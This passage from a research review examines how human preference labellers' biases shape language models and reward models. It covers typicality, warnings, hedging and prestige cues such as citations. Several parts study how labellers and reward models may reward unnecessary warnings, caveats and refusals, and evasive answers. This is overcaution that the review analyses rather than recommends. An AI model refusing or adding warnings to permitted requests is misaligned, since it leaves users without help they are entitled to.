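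Evidence also suggests that much of the change happens before preference data is used. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then training on preference pairs. At each stage, they had the models write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and used the other family's base model to measure how predictable the stories were. Compared with the base model's stories, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after preference training. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%.

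By that measure, preference training added no predictability, but stories written after it were more predictable to each family's own fully trained model than stories written before it. The study also measured how predictable individual stories were, not how similar they were to one another, so preference labels could still have reduced variety. Still, it suggests checking the examples the model imitated before blaming labellers for bland writing.

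To restore variety, Zhang and colleagues ask the trained model for several answers along with their probabilities. In creative writing this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for several at once. The jokes' diversity score averaged 30.0 for single requests, 58.8 for a list and 62.5 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method about as good as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. The method works about equally well whatever removed the variety, so its success is little evidence about labellers.

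### Why do surprising stories spread if labellers prefer the predictable?

People say they would pass on surprising urban legends, and Stubbersfield cites a study in which more surprising news articles were shared more widely. If labellers behaved like these readers, α should be negative.

Distinguishing surprising events from surprising words resolves some of the conflict. In *Three Little Pigs*, the wolf blows down two houses and then fails at the third. The ending is surprising because it breaks the pattern the story has set up, but the language is very ordinary. Stubbersfield notes that this structure appears in folktales and jokes around the world, and that advertisements built on it get more views on YouTube.

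A twist like this barely changes a story's average surprise per token. Suppose a story has 200 tokens with an average surprise of 2 nats (the unit of surprise when using natural logarithms), and a twist raises ten of those tokens from 2 nats to 6. The average rises by 0.2 nats. With α at 0.57, the story's chance of beating a version without the twist falls from 50% to about 47%. Even slight enjoyment of the twist would offset that drop. So labellers could like surprising stories and still produce a positive α.

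Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to ease of processing. Psychologists have found that text seems truer and better when it is easy to read, and that people come to like things they encounter often. If this explanation is right, labellers should penalise awkward wording more than unexpected content, and the bias should grow when they are tired or in a hurry. Researchers could easily test these predictions by rewording the same story or giving labellers less time. They can't use the HelpSteer estimate to test them because it comes from existing ratings collected for another purpose.

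The instructions may matter more. HelpSteer's labellers rated helpfulness, and someone who asks how to descale a kettle doesn't want a surprising answer, whereas people who read urban legends judge them as stories. α could plausibly be positive for practical questions and close to zero, or even negative, for jokes and fiction. That would weaken the argument in *Verbalized Sampling*, which uses an α estimated from general helpfulness ratings to explain a lack of variety in creative writing. Estimating α separately for each kind of prompt would help to test this.

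Labellers could also appear to prefer familiar content because of the answers they are given to choose from. The surprising urban legends still in circulation tend to be well made, because they have survived many retellings. But a model produces its unusual answers partly by chance, and many are just bad. A labeller who rejects them for being bad will look, in the data, like one who dislikes surprises. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite research showing that raising a model's randomness makes its text incoherent more reliably than it makes it original. When they tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr, so many were broken that they could not make a clean comparison.

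The instructions and the choice of answers seem to be better explanations, because either could produce a positive α even if labellers had no preference for familiar text itself. A fair test would have skilled writers produce pairs of equally good answers, one conventional and one unusual, then ask some labellers which answer is more helpful and others which they enjoyed more.

### What to look for in preference data

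The implications of the stereotype and gossip experiments for labels still need a direct test. Typicality bias is another reason to expect labellers to reward stereotypes, because a base model usually assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version of a sentence.

How much this matters again depends on whether the bias applies per token or to the whole answer. Suppose a base model gives "she" a probability of 80% and "he" 20% as the first pronoun for a nurse, and two 100-token answers differ only in that word. Their log-probabilities differ by 1.39 in total, or about 0.014 per token. If α is 0.57 and applies per token, labellers would choose the answer with "she" about 50.2% of the time, a preference too small to detect. If the same α applied to the total, they would choose it 69% of the time. The HelpSteer estimate supports the smaller figure. Any sizeable preference for stereotypes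 in the labels would therefore have to come from something other than predictable wording, such as labellers' own beliefs or their guesses about what other labellers will choose.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traces reward-model biases to features of the training data. Researchers could similarly count how often stereotypical details, or passages about people's relationships, appear in the chosen and rejected answers. A difference would be worth knowing about, but it might not show that labellers favour this content, because answers containing it probably differ from others in many other ways.

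Matched pairs would avoid that problem. For stereotypes, the conventional version should win slightly more than half the time, and by a wider margin where employers reward agreement. Labellers who are wary of stereotypes could easily reverse that result, especially if their guidelines mention them. For social content, the answer about the quarrelling sisters should beat the one about taxpayers A and B by a small margin when both are on the screen, and by a larger one when labellers judge from memory.

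## Do labellers favour bad news and warnings?

Labellers probably favour an answer that contains a relevant warning, especially when the alternative omits it, though the evidence for this comes from psychology experiments that didn't involve judging chatbots. There is little sign that labellers favour gloomy answers, and they seem to mark answers down for sounding unsure. The evidence about tone and uncertainty comes from votes on chatbots, preference data and reward models, but it rarely separates the effect of an answer's wording from the effect of its quality.

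### Experiments on bad news and danger

*The sky is falling* (Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, 2017) tested whether bad news survives retelling better than good news by passing a story along 92 chains of four people. The story contained good, bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and people gave the ambiguous events an increasingly bad meaning as the story moved along the chain. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants who watched a video meant to raise their anxiety didn't pass on more bad news than those who watched one meant to lower it.

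Acerbi's experiments compared bad news only with neutral news, so this comparison with good news is useful. But it still depends on memory, and it used a story. In Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of the experiment, Piers Kelly argues that fiction needs a problem to be interesting, while people accept that the truth can be dull. If that explains the result, we shouldn't expect the same from someone judging advice about soap. In the same discussion, Thomas Müller suggests that good events might also survive better than neutral ones, which the experiment didn't test. Labellers who followed that pattern would prefer a cheerful or gloomy answer to a flat one.

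Blaine and Boyer (2018) took memory out of the task and separated danger from other bad news. According to the American Council on Science and Health, 25 people read eight sentences about a product such as hair dye or running shoes. Two sentences mentioned a danger, two mentioned some other drawback and four were neutral. They chose seven sentences to share, another 25 people chose six of those, and so on for five rounds. People kept the dangers most often, followed by the other drawbacks. The dangers were still kept most often when the text called them rare or gave them a probability of 2%. In the abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2017) reprints, Blaine and Boyer conclude that a general negativity bias doesn't explain the preference.

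However, when the researchers added likely benefits to the descriptions, participants passed these on almost as often as the unlikely dangers. The gap was much wider when participants chose what to learn more about. They wanted more detail about unlikely dangers 63% of the time, compared with 38% for other drawbacks and 34% for likely benefits. But wanting more detail doesn't necessarily lead a labeller to rate an answer highly. A labeller who reads that a hair dye can burn the scalp will want to know how often, and might mark the answer down as incomplete if it leaves that out.

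Belief is more relevant to labelling than curiosity. When Fessler and colleagues repeated their experiment on hazards and benefits with 977 people, they found almost the same gap. Believability ratings averaged 4.59 for the hazard wording and 4.16 for the benefit wording. The gap varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 1.06. If it follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of participants found the hazards more believable.

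People who saw the world as more dangerous believed warnings more, but the link was weak. The gap would be only about 0.09 points wider for a person one standard deviation above average in seeing danger. Hiring labellers who see the world as less dangerous would therefore do little to remove the bias.

Fessler and colleagues also point out that the two wordings mean different things in conversation. A person who mentions that 4 in 100 users get a rash is usually giving a warning, while a person who mentions that 96 in 100 do not is usually making a recommendation. A labeller who prefers the first version might be responding sensibly to the implied advice. Even when both versions give the same statistic, we can't fully tell whether a labeller prefers negative wording or wants to be warned.

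### Why a warning looks competent

*Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015) reports the experiment most like labelling. American participants read two descriptions of the same thing side by side, identical except for one sentence, and chose which writer seemed more competent. In one pair, the first writer warned that pressing control keys while installing a program could damage the hard disk, and the second said that the installer would check the disk's condition. In other pairs, the second writer mentioned a drawback instead, such as a confusing manual.

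| Topic | Other description | Chose the writer who mentioned a danger | Chose the other writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon trek | neutral | 73.0% | 21.6% |
| Amazon trek | negative | 71.3% | 24.8% |
| Computer program | neutral | 68.5% | 26.1% |
| Computer program | negative | 72.9% | 24.0% |
| Wildebeest stew | neutral | 55.9% | 40.5% |
| Wildebeest stew | negative | 60.5% | 34.9% |
| Washing machine | negative | 66.9% | 33.1% |
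| Nappies | negative | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Seaside resort | negative | 42.5% | 57.5% |

The rest chose "don't know". The nappies and the resort fit the pattern, because people in an earlier test had seen almost as much danger in the negative sentence as in the threatening one.

Boyer and Parren compared these figures with a chance level of one-third, because there were three options. Since hardly anyone chose "don't know", one-half is a fairer standard. By that standard, the result for the stew against a neutral description, 62 people to 45, could easily be due to chance. The results for the trek and the program are still very clear. In the Bradley-Terry model, a split of 73% to 24% corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1, so a bias of this size in labels would be easy to notice.

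This preference might be reasonable, though. The warning about control keys tells the reader what to avoid, while the remark about the manual gives the reader nothing to do. People in the earlier test rated all the sentences as useful, but a specific instruction is still good evidence that the writer knows the program. A test that isolated the effect of danger would have the other writer offer an equally specific tip, such as a key that speeds up installation.

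In one of two further experiments relevant to labelling, 69 people read the descriptions one after the other and rated how useful each was. The first description they saw got an average rating of 5.4 if it mentioned the danger and 5.5 if it didn't. The warning raised the rating only when people had already read a description that lacked it. There was also weaker evidence that people rated the neutral description lower after reading the warning, perhaps because the writer who left it out now seemed careless. Labellers who see two answers side by side can make the same comparison.

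In the other experiment, 68 people also chose which writer seemed more honest and which seemed more pleasant. They more often picked the writer who mentioned a danger as competent and the other writer as pleasant, and their choices on honesty were close to chance. The effect of a warning on labels could therefore depend on which of these qualities the labeller has in mind.

### When the audience changes the result

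In Fay and colleagues' research, the preference for negative content disappeared when people had a listener, but it can return when speaker and listener know each other well. Stubbersfield describes studies of long-term relationships, where people care more about being useful and honest than about seeming nice. People are also more willing to tell fellow group members a negative rumour about their group than a positive one, but they prefer to tell outsiders good things about the outsiders' group.

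Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that people preferred positive stories even to stories about threats, which seems to contradict Blaine and Boyer. But Blaine and Boyer's participants chose among facts about products that the next reader might use. A warning about hair dye could help that reader, while a frightening story about a stranger is mostly just unpleasant to read. If usefulness explains the difference, labellers should favour warnings in practical advice but not in fiction.

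A chatbot's user is usually a stranger, which should make labellers favour good news. But the user has also asked for help, so useful bad news should appeal to labellers too. Their choices may depend on whether they picture the chatbot as a friendly assistant or a doctor.

### What each bias predicts

Negativity bias would lead labellers to reward gloomy answers in general, while threat bias would lead them to reward warnings, and possibly some caveats and refusals. The table applies this distinction to the question of whether washing with antibacterial soap every day is safe.

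| Answer | Negativity bias | Threat bias |
|---|---|---|
| "It's overpriced and smells like a hospital." | favoured | no effect |
| "Daily use can cause a rash." | favoured | favoured |
| "It's probably fine, but I'm not certain." | little effect | perhaps slightly favoured |
| "I can't advise on that. Please ask a doctor." | little effect | favoured if it suggests danger |

The predictions for the last two answers need an extra step of reasoning because neither answer mentions a danger. A labeller who fears the harm from a wrong answer may accept an unnecessary refusal as the less serious mistake. This applies the smoke-detector argument to the chatbot's behaviour instead of to a belief about soap. The experiments on belief and competence don't test this application.

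The word "caveat" covers both warnings about the world, such as "See a doctor if your skin cracks", and hedges about the speaker's knowledge, such as "I may be wrong". If labellers like warnings and dislike hedges, a researcher who counts both as caveats could find no preference.

### One-word answers

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested how ten open reward models respond to positive and negative words. They asked each model "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. One small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to answers such as "LOVE" and "felicity", and some of its lowest to "murderers" and "Hitler".

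The researchers then matched the scores to word lists in which experts had rated each word's emotional tone. One list runs from −5 for the most negative words to 5 for the most positive. For each model, they fitted one line to the scores of the positive words and another to the scores of the negative words. The steeper the line for the positive words, the further a strongly positive word scores above a mildly positive one.

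The line was steeper for positive words in eight of the ten models, and in nine when the researchers changed "greatest" to "best". With "worst", negative words scored higher and the line was on average steeper for them, although it was steeper in only five models. The models tended to make finer distinctions among the kind of words the question called for. Christian and colleagues compare this to human framing effects, and suggest that asking labellers only which answer is better, never which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to harmful content.

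None of this is strong evidence about whether labellers have a negativity bias. "Love" is a better answer than "murder" to a question about the greatest thing ever, so even a labeller who favours bad news would choose it. The slopes also measure how widely the scores spread, not whether the model scores good news above bad when both are equally correct. And a single word like "fire" can name a danger but can't warn anyone about it the way "don't use this heater near curtains" does.

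Christian and colleagues also did not compare the scores with the labellers' choices used to train the models, and they note that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Reward models usually learn from full answers, so training may, as a side effect, give single tokens scores that no labeller would endorse.

One result looks more like an aversion to negative content. When Christian and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring short answers in the small Gemma-based model, the best three-token answer they found for the "greatest" question scored 9.4, but the best for the "worst" question scored only 4.6. They suggest that the model may avoid negative sentiment even when the question calls for it. However, training compares answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts need not be on the same scale. The gap could reflect a lower baseline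 for the "worst" question.

Christian and colleagues compared reward models' rankings with 1.8 million human choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. The visitors ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models ranked it substantially higher. The models' rankings also matched the visitors' less closely among the bottom 100 items than among the top 100. These results don't support the idea that reward models are especially sensitive to bad things, though the visitors were volunteers and probably not the people whose labels trained the models.

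In the same data, more frequent English words scored higher in all ten reward models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words tend to be more common, so the researchers repeated the analysis with emotional tone held constant. The effect then appeared in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". Much of the apparent preference for common words under "best" was therefore a preference for positive ones. The result for "worst" is better evidence of typicality bias, but word frequency is a crude measure of how predictable an answer is, and the preference could come from the base model instead of the labels.

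### Cheerful answers

Votes on full answers come closer to the labeller's task. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Arena, which runs the site, used a language model to rate the chatbots' tone on a five-level scale. Very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time and neutral ones 64%. When Arena adjusted its 2025 rankings for style, tone and emojis, expressive models such as Grok-3 fell and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

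The classifier had instructions to judge only the chatbot's manner and to ignore how positive or negative the subject was. It counted an answer as negative if it was dismissive, critical or frustrated, so a bad diagnosis delivered warmly should not count as negative. The votes therefore show that people dislike an unfriendly chatbot. They don't show whether people prefer good news, so they don't contradict negativity bias.

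Better models may also be more cheerful, which would inflate the 78% win rate. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an earlier copy of the same analysis, reports a regression that estimates the effect of tone separately from each model's strength. The coefficient was 0.042 for a very positive tone and −0.052 for a negative one. If these are ordinary log-odds, changing a negative answer to a very positive one would raise its chance of winning from 50% to only about 52%. The true effect may be larger if the analysts rescaled the data first, but it is probably much smaller than the raw win rate suggests.

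Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking a chatbot to insult them and rewarding it for doing so properly. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, which fits Müller's suggestion that people prefer either kind of emotion to none. Both results suggest that the tone labellers want depends heavily on the request.

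### Hedges and refusals

Hedging is the only feature here with evidence from labels, reward models and trained models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain that", and phrases that weaken it, such as "I think". In preference datasets, strengthening phrases were slightly more common in the rejected answers, so labellers showed no preference for them. But labellers tended to reject answers with weakening phrases. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82, and weakened ones even less. Models trained with RLHF used more strengthening than weakening phrases, while base models and models trained only to follow instructions did the opposite.

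These results are consistent with each other, but they come from separate tests, and the labels were not from matched pairs. Writers hedge more when they know less, so labellers may have rejected many hedged answers because the answers were wrong or thin. The reward model may then have learned to penalise hedging itself.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) controls for this by adding a hedge to an answer without changing its content. If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U an expression of uncertainty, the scores should follow this order:

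r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

Under this rule, if the question is about Australia's capital, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Canberra" should lose to a plain "Canberra" but beat a confident "Sydney". The reward models often broke the rule, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. This is good evidence of a bias in reward models, but it doesn't show that labellers have the same bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, for example, reports that reward models departed from human preferences on vague answers more than half the time.

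A dislike of hedges is compatible with threat bias. Boyer and Parren's writers gained from a warning because it made them look competent, and a hedge has the opposite effect. But the results are evidence against the broader idea that labellers reward every kind of caution. "This soap can cause a rash" should do better than "this soap might cause a rash, but I'm not sure", even though the second is more cautious.

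The evidence on refusals is weaker. In Christian and colleagues' tests, the one-word answers "depends" and "impossible" scored well for both the best and the worst thing ever. Longer answers that stressed how subjective the question was also scored well, particularly for "worst". This suggests that some reward models give high scores to evasive answers to unpleasant questions. But neither question has a correct answer, so evasion may be reasonable, and it has little to do with refusing a dangerous request.

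### Guidelines and politeness

Guidelines can create or suppress a preference for warnings, so a reward for warnings in ordinary preference data is weak evidence of an evolved bias. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness explains why one model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence.

Politeness sometimes works against the bias, but mostly by changing how an answer delivers bad news. A labeller can reward "do be careful, this can irritate dry skin" for both its warmth and its warning. The conflict is sharper when the warning is unwelcome, for example when someone proudly describes a business plan and asks for feedback. The competent answer may then not be the pleasant one, and the guidelines have to specify which quality matters more.

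In an invented example, a warning adds 0.8 to an answer's score for competence and takes 0.8 off its score for pleasantness. If labellers give competence three-quarters of the weight, the answer with the warning has a net advantage of 0.4 and wins about 60% of the time. If they weigh the two equally, the advantage disappears, although each labeller still rates the answer with the warning as more competent. A researcher who saw only the overall choices would wrongly conclude that the bias was absent.

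Specific instructions probably override the bias more reliably than general ones. A labeller who must deduct points for any warning that doesn't apply to the user has a clear reason to reject an alarming answer, unlike one who is told only to reward "helpful" answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that labellers under time pressure may rely on superficial features. Danger is easy to notice, so a hurried labeller with a vague guideline is most likely to reward an unnecessary warning.

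## Do labellers defer to prestige and to signs of expertise?

Labellers seem to reward signs of expertise, such as citations and a confident tone, mainly when they can't easily judge the content themselves. There is much less evidence that they defer to prestige. Prestige has had only weak effects in experiments that compare it with content, and a chatbot's answer rarely comes with an author labellers could admire.

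### Why people follow the prestigious

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that people willingly defer to those with more skill to gain access to them. A young hunter learns more by spending time with the best hunter in the camp, and offers praise and favours in exchange for that time. Newcomers can then look for the person whom others already watch, flatter and copy, rather than working out for themselves who is skilled.

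Prestige is a useful shortcut because skill can be hard to see. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, note that where large game is scattered, a hunter's returns depend on much besides skill. A learner also can't tell which of a good hunter's habits matter. The hunter's success might come from the bow or from a good night's sleep, so Henrich and Gil-White expect people to copy many habits, even if some, such as carrying a magic charm, are useless.

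Prestige differs from dominance, which brings deference through fear, from success, which people can observe directly, and from expertise, which a person can have without anyone noticing. In principle, a labeller responds to expertise when they choose an answer because it is correct, and to prestige when they choose it because it quotes a famous doctor.

Prestige is an imperfect guide to expertise. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe two studies of the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. One found no clear link between a man's knowledge of medicinal plants and how often others named him as important for his personal qualities. The other found that good hunters were more respected but had no more influence in settling village disputes, whereas schooling and fluent Spanish did bring influence. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters with better reputations had better aim and knew more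 about animal calls, but they did not have sharper eyesight.

The best evidence that people use prestige comes from an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues, which Jiménez and Mesoudi's review covers. Participants designed virtual arrowheads and could copy other people's designs. They were more likely to copy a design that others had spent a long time looking at. Once scores were also visible, participants used viewing time and scores about equally, even though the two were unrelated. This contradicts a prediction in the review that people should rely on success instead of prestige when they can see success directly. However, participants had relied on viewing time for two rounds before they saw any scores, so they may have continued out of habit.

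### Prestige against content

*Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested prestige and content in the same experiment. 163 people in Britain and the United States listened to two invented creation stories, one in a high-prestige accent (Received Pronunciation) and one in a low-prestige accent (West Country for British listeners, Southern for Americans). After each story, they played a memory game for about five minutes and then retold the story aloud.

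Participants recalled only 14.3% of the statements. The prestigious accent raised the odds of recalling a statement by 16%, which would raise the share recalled from about 14% to 16%. Information about survival raised the odds by 86%, and social and negative emotional information raised them further. Impossible biology, such as spiders turning into other animals, had the largest effect, multiplying the odds by 7.6. Berl and colleagues suspect repetition explains some of this, because the spiders change four times in a row.

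The speaker's accent made a clear difference to statements that contained none of the content types in the study. People may rely on who is speaking when the content gives them little guidance. If labellers behave the same way, signs of expertise should influence their choices most when two answers seem about equally good.

Acerbi and Tehrani (2018), in *Did Einstein Really Say that?*, used a task much closer to labelling. They showed people two quotations on the same topic, credited one to a famous man and the other to an invented name, and asked which was more inspirational. They paired names and quotations at random. They excluded the 39 of 200 participants who preferred a string of nonsense in a control question.

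The remaining 161 showed no significant preference for the famous names, even when the quotation was about science and the name belonged to a famous scientist. A quotation's success depended instead on how often a separate group had chosen it with no name attached. But each of the three groups of topics had only 322 choices, so a preference of only 53% or 54% for famous names could easily have gone undetected. An effect of fame as large as that of the warnings in Boyer and Parren's experiments is very unlikely.

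In another experiment, Acerbi and Tehrani replaced the names with the number of people who had supposedly chosen each quotation. One number was about three times the other. Participants did prefer the popular quotations, but they didn't choose them more than 75% of the time, the threshold for strict conformity. A labeller who could see how others had voted might follow the votes more readily than they would follow a famous name.

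Jiménez and Mesoudi give several reasons not to generalise from the quotations. Choosing one requires no expertise and a bad choice has no consequences, whereas prestige should matter most when a task is hard and the result is important. Participants may also have assumed that the invented names belonged to important people they hadn't heard of. The review adds that liking a quotation isn't the same as passing it on, but this objection hardly applies to labellers, whose job is to say which text they prefer.

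Other studies in the review suggest that prestige influences some judgements more than others. In one, telling people that a picture belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York impressed art experts but had little effect on laypeople. In an exploratory analysis of another, anti-vaccination messages influenced people's decisions especially strongly when they came from doctors. Berl and colleagues measured memory, so their small effect may understate how much a respected source changes belief, which is closer to what a labeller has to judge.

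From these experiments on stories and quotations and a study of conspiracy theories, Stubbersfield concludes that content biases matter at least as much as context biases such as prestige. That is limited evidence for a general ranking. Jiménez and Mesoudi call the support for prestige bias mixed and note that few studies have tested it. Some of those studies don't separate prestige from power or familiarity. For example, five-year-olds copied pointless actions more often from their head teacher than from a stranger, but the head teacher also had authority over them.

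### What could stand in for prestige in a chatbot's answer?

Labellers often don't know which model wrote an answer, and the voting sites in this section hide the models' names until people have voted, so a company's reputation can't directly influence the choice. Labellers also can't see whom other people admire, which is the central cue in Henrich and Gil-White's theory. The remaining cues are signs of expertise in the text itself, such as citations, jargon, a confident tone and claims to credentials.

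Jiménez and Mesoudi include confidence and job titles among the cues people use to infer competence. They warn that confidence is easier to fake than the respect of other people. A language model can fake confidence even more easily, because it can write in any tone on request.

Citations can lend an answer the prestige of whoever wrote the source, but they also let a reader check the claim. Labellers who prefer answers with citations could therefore be deferring to the source or could want to check the claim for themselves.

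### Three studies of citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from the public on pairs of answers by chatbots, nearly all of which could search the web. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much a lead in each feature would change an answer's chance of winning. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, so a typical lead in citations would raise that chance from 50% to about 55%.

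For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, and either would raise a response's chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

People seem to have rewarded citations without reading them, but there are other possible explanations. The citations labelled "irrelevant" included sources on neighbouring topics and sources that fell slightly short of supporting the claim, and a reader might still find some of these useful. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. Models that retrieved more web pages tended to cite more of them, so a long list of citations was partly a sign of a thorough search. However, models trained to reason at length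 cited fewer sources than similar models and generally did better.

Users were slightly more likely to prefer answers that cited technical sites, community platforms such as Substack or social media such as TikTok, and slightly less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia. Each effect would change an answer's chances by at most about two percentage points. Even so, these effects fit poorly with the idea that users defer to prestigious sources, because few people would consider TikTok more prestigious than an encyclopaedia. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers, they found that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough.

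Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar site for questions about scientific literature, and collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers. The first phase involved 102 people who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. The number of citations hardly mattered to these voters, with a coefficient of 0.039. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 54%. Citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim had a coefficient of −0.154, which would lower it to about 46%.

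Researchers may also have different ideas about which sources deserve respect. Four researchers who compared SciArena with commercial chatbots found the chatbots' occasional citations of blogs and media articles less trustworthy. Jiménez and Mesoudi similarly note that a suit may earn little respect among punks.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They also analysed 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators from ResearchQA, another dataset of scientific questions. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as:

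H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. If an answer cites four papers once each, H is 2. If another answer cites one paper five times and three others once each, H is about 1.55, although that answer has twice as many citations.

Experts preferred fewer but more diverse citations. The table compares the three studies, with coefficients from the first two converted into changes from a 50% chance of winning. Figures show the effect, in percentage points, of a typical lead in the feature, or of one standard deviation in Hou and colleagues' study.

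| Analysis | Judges | More citations | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miroyan and colleagues | the public | +5 | supporting +7, irrelevant +7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | researchers | +1 | supporting +4, irrelevant or contradicting −4 |
| Hou and colleagues, SciArena votes | researchers | −3.5 | more diverse +1.8 |
| Hou and colleagues, ResearchQA | PhD-level annotators | −6.5 | more diverse +11.7, mismatched references −10.1 |

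A mismatched reference is a citation in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. It can be a sign that the model invented a source. The experts' dislike of mismatches suggests that they don't simply accept any reference they see, though a mismatch is much easier to spot than a fake reference with a convincing title. The ResearchQA estimates also come from a very small sample and cover only two models.

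### Why do the citation studies disagree?

The two analyses of the SciArena votes probably conflict because they hold different things constant. An answer with more citations usually cites more sources, so the small positive effect that Zhao and colleagues found may include the benefit of those extra sources. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of more citations while holding diversity, length and the amount of unique content constant, so the extra citations mostly repeat papers already cited. Experts may therefore dislike repeated citations without disliking well-referenced answers.

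Expertise is a plausible reason why the public rewarded irrelevant citations and researchers penalised bad ones, a difference that statistical controls don't so easily explain. Someone who works on a topic may know what a cited paper found and notice when the answer gets it wrong, whereas a member of the public looking up an unfamiliar subject has little to check the claim against.

Access to the sources may matter as well. Hou and colleagues report that the judges in both scientific datasets could consult the cited papers. Search Arena users could presumably open the cited web pages too, but the votes don't show who did. The researchers who served as judges also had professional experience of checking references and, in the first phase, training for the task. Expertise, effort and access were all present in the same group, so their effects are hard to separate.

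The sites also differed in whether a longer list of references could indicate a wider search. It could in Search Arena, but not in SciArena, where both models in a pair received the same retrieved passages. Users of the two sites might therefore have followed the same sensible rule and still produced different coefficients.

Even the findings on bad citations are hard to compare directly, because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, while Miroyan and colleagues kept them apart. If researchers strongly dislike contradicting citations but don't mind irrelevant ones, the coefficient for the combined category would still be negative. All three studies are also correlational. A fair comparison would give experts and the public the same answers, with randomly assigned citations.

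### Confidence, jargon and credentials

An older experiment deliberately varied the tone of the answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, and either technical or simple. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

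Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They thought unsure answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The unsure answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. These results exclude refusals, which became much more common when models were told to sound unsure.

The researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex, jargon-heavy answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates of errors hardly changed. So they trusted a confident tone, a poor guide to accuracy, and gave little credit for technical language, even though it was a better guide. This is evidence against a general tendency to believe whatever sounds expert. However, assertiveness and complexity were hard to separate, because people also rated simple answers as less assertive. The researchers were also not specialists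 in every topic, so their error counts may be imperfect.

In the same study, answers that people rated more assertive also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show that confidence caused the high scores. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same level of quality. They treat this only as preliminary evidence about training, since the models differed in other ways.

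Labellers' general impression of an answer's quality could explain part of the result. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong question, which were irrelevant but should have been no less true. Crowdworkers still marked them as containing more factual errors. If irrelevance can worsen a labeller's overall impression of an answer and so lower its accuracy rating, a confident tone could improve that impression and raise the rating, without the labeller thinking about the writer's expertise.

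The later results on hedging in *Relying on the Unreliable* suggest that labellers penalise doubt more than they reward extra confidence. The older experiment is broadly consistent with this, since its worst-rated answers were the ones that sounded unsure, and sounding authoritative raised ratings only slightly. If this pattern holds, a model can get most of the benefit of confidence by stating its answers plainly, without boasting.

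Claims to credentials are a more difficult case because a chatbot has no medical degree. A labeller who takes "as a cardiologist, I recommend" at face value may trust the answer more, but the claim may count as a fault under the labelling guidelines. Hosking and colleagues had an error category for answers in which the chatbot acts as if it were a person. An answer can still cite someone else's credentials, such as those of "a cardiologist at Harvard". To test whether this sways labellers, researchers could attribute the same correct advice to the Harvard cardiologist in one answer and to a cardiologist at a little-known hospital in the other. Both sources have relevant expertise, so a clear preference for Harvard would be better evidence of prestige bias than a preference for a cardiologist over an anonymous blogger.

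### Prestige bias or reasonable inference?

Preferring an answer with citations can be sensible even for someone who never opens them. Suppose 70% of answers with citations are correct, compared with 60% of answers without. If a labeller sees one of each and only one is correct, the answer with citations is the correct one about 61% of the time, so a labeller with no other information should choose it.

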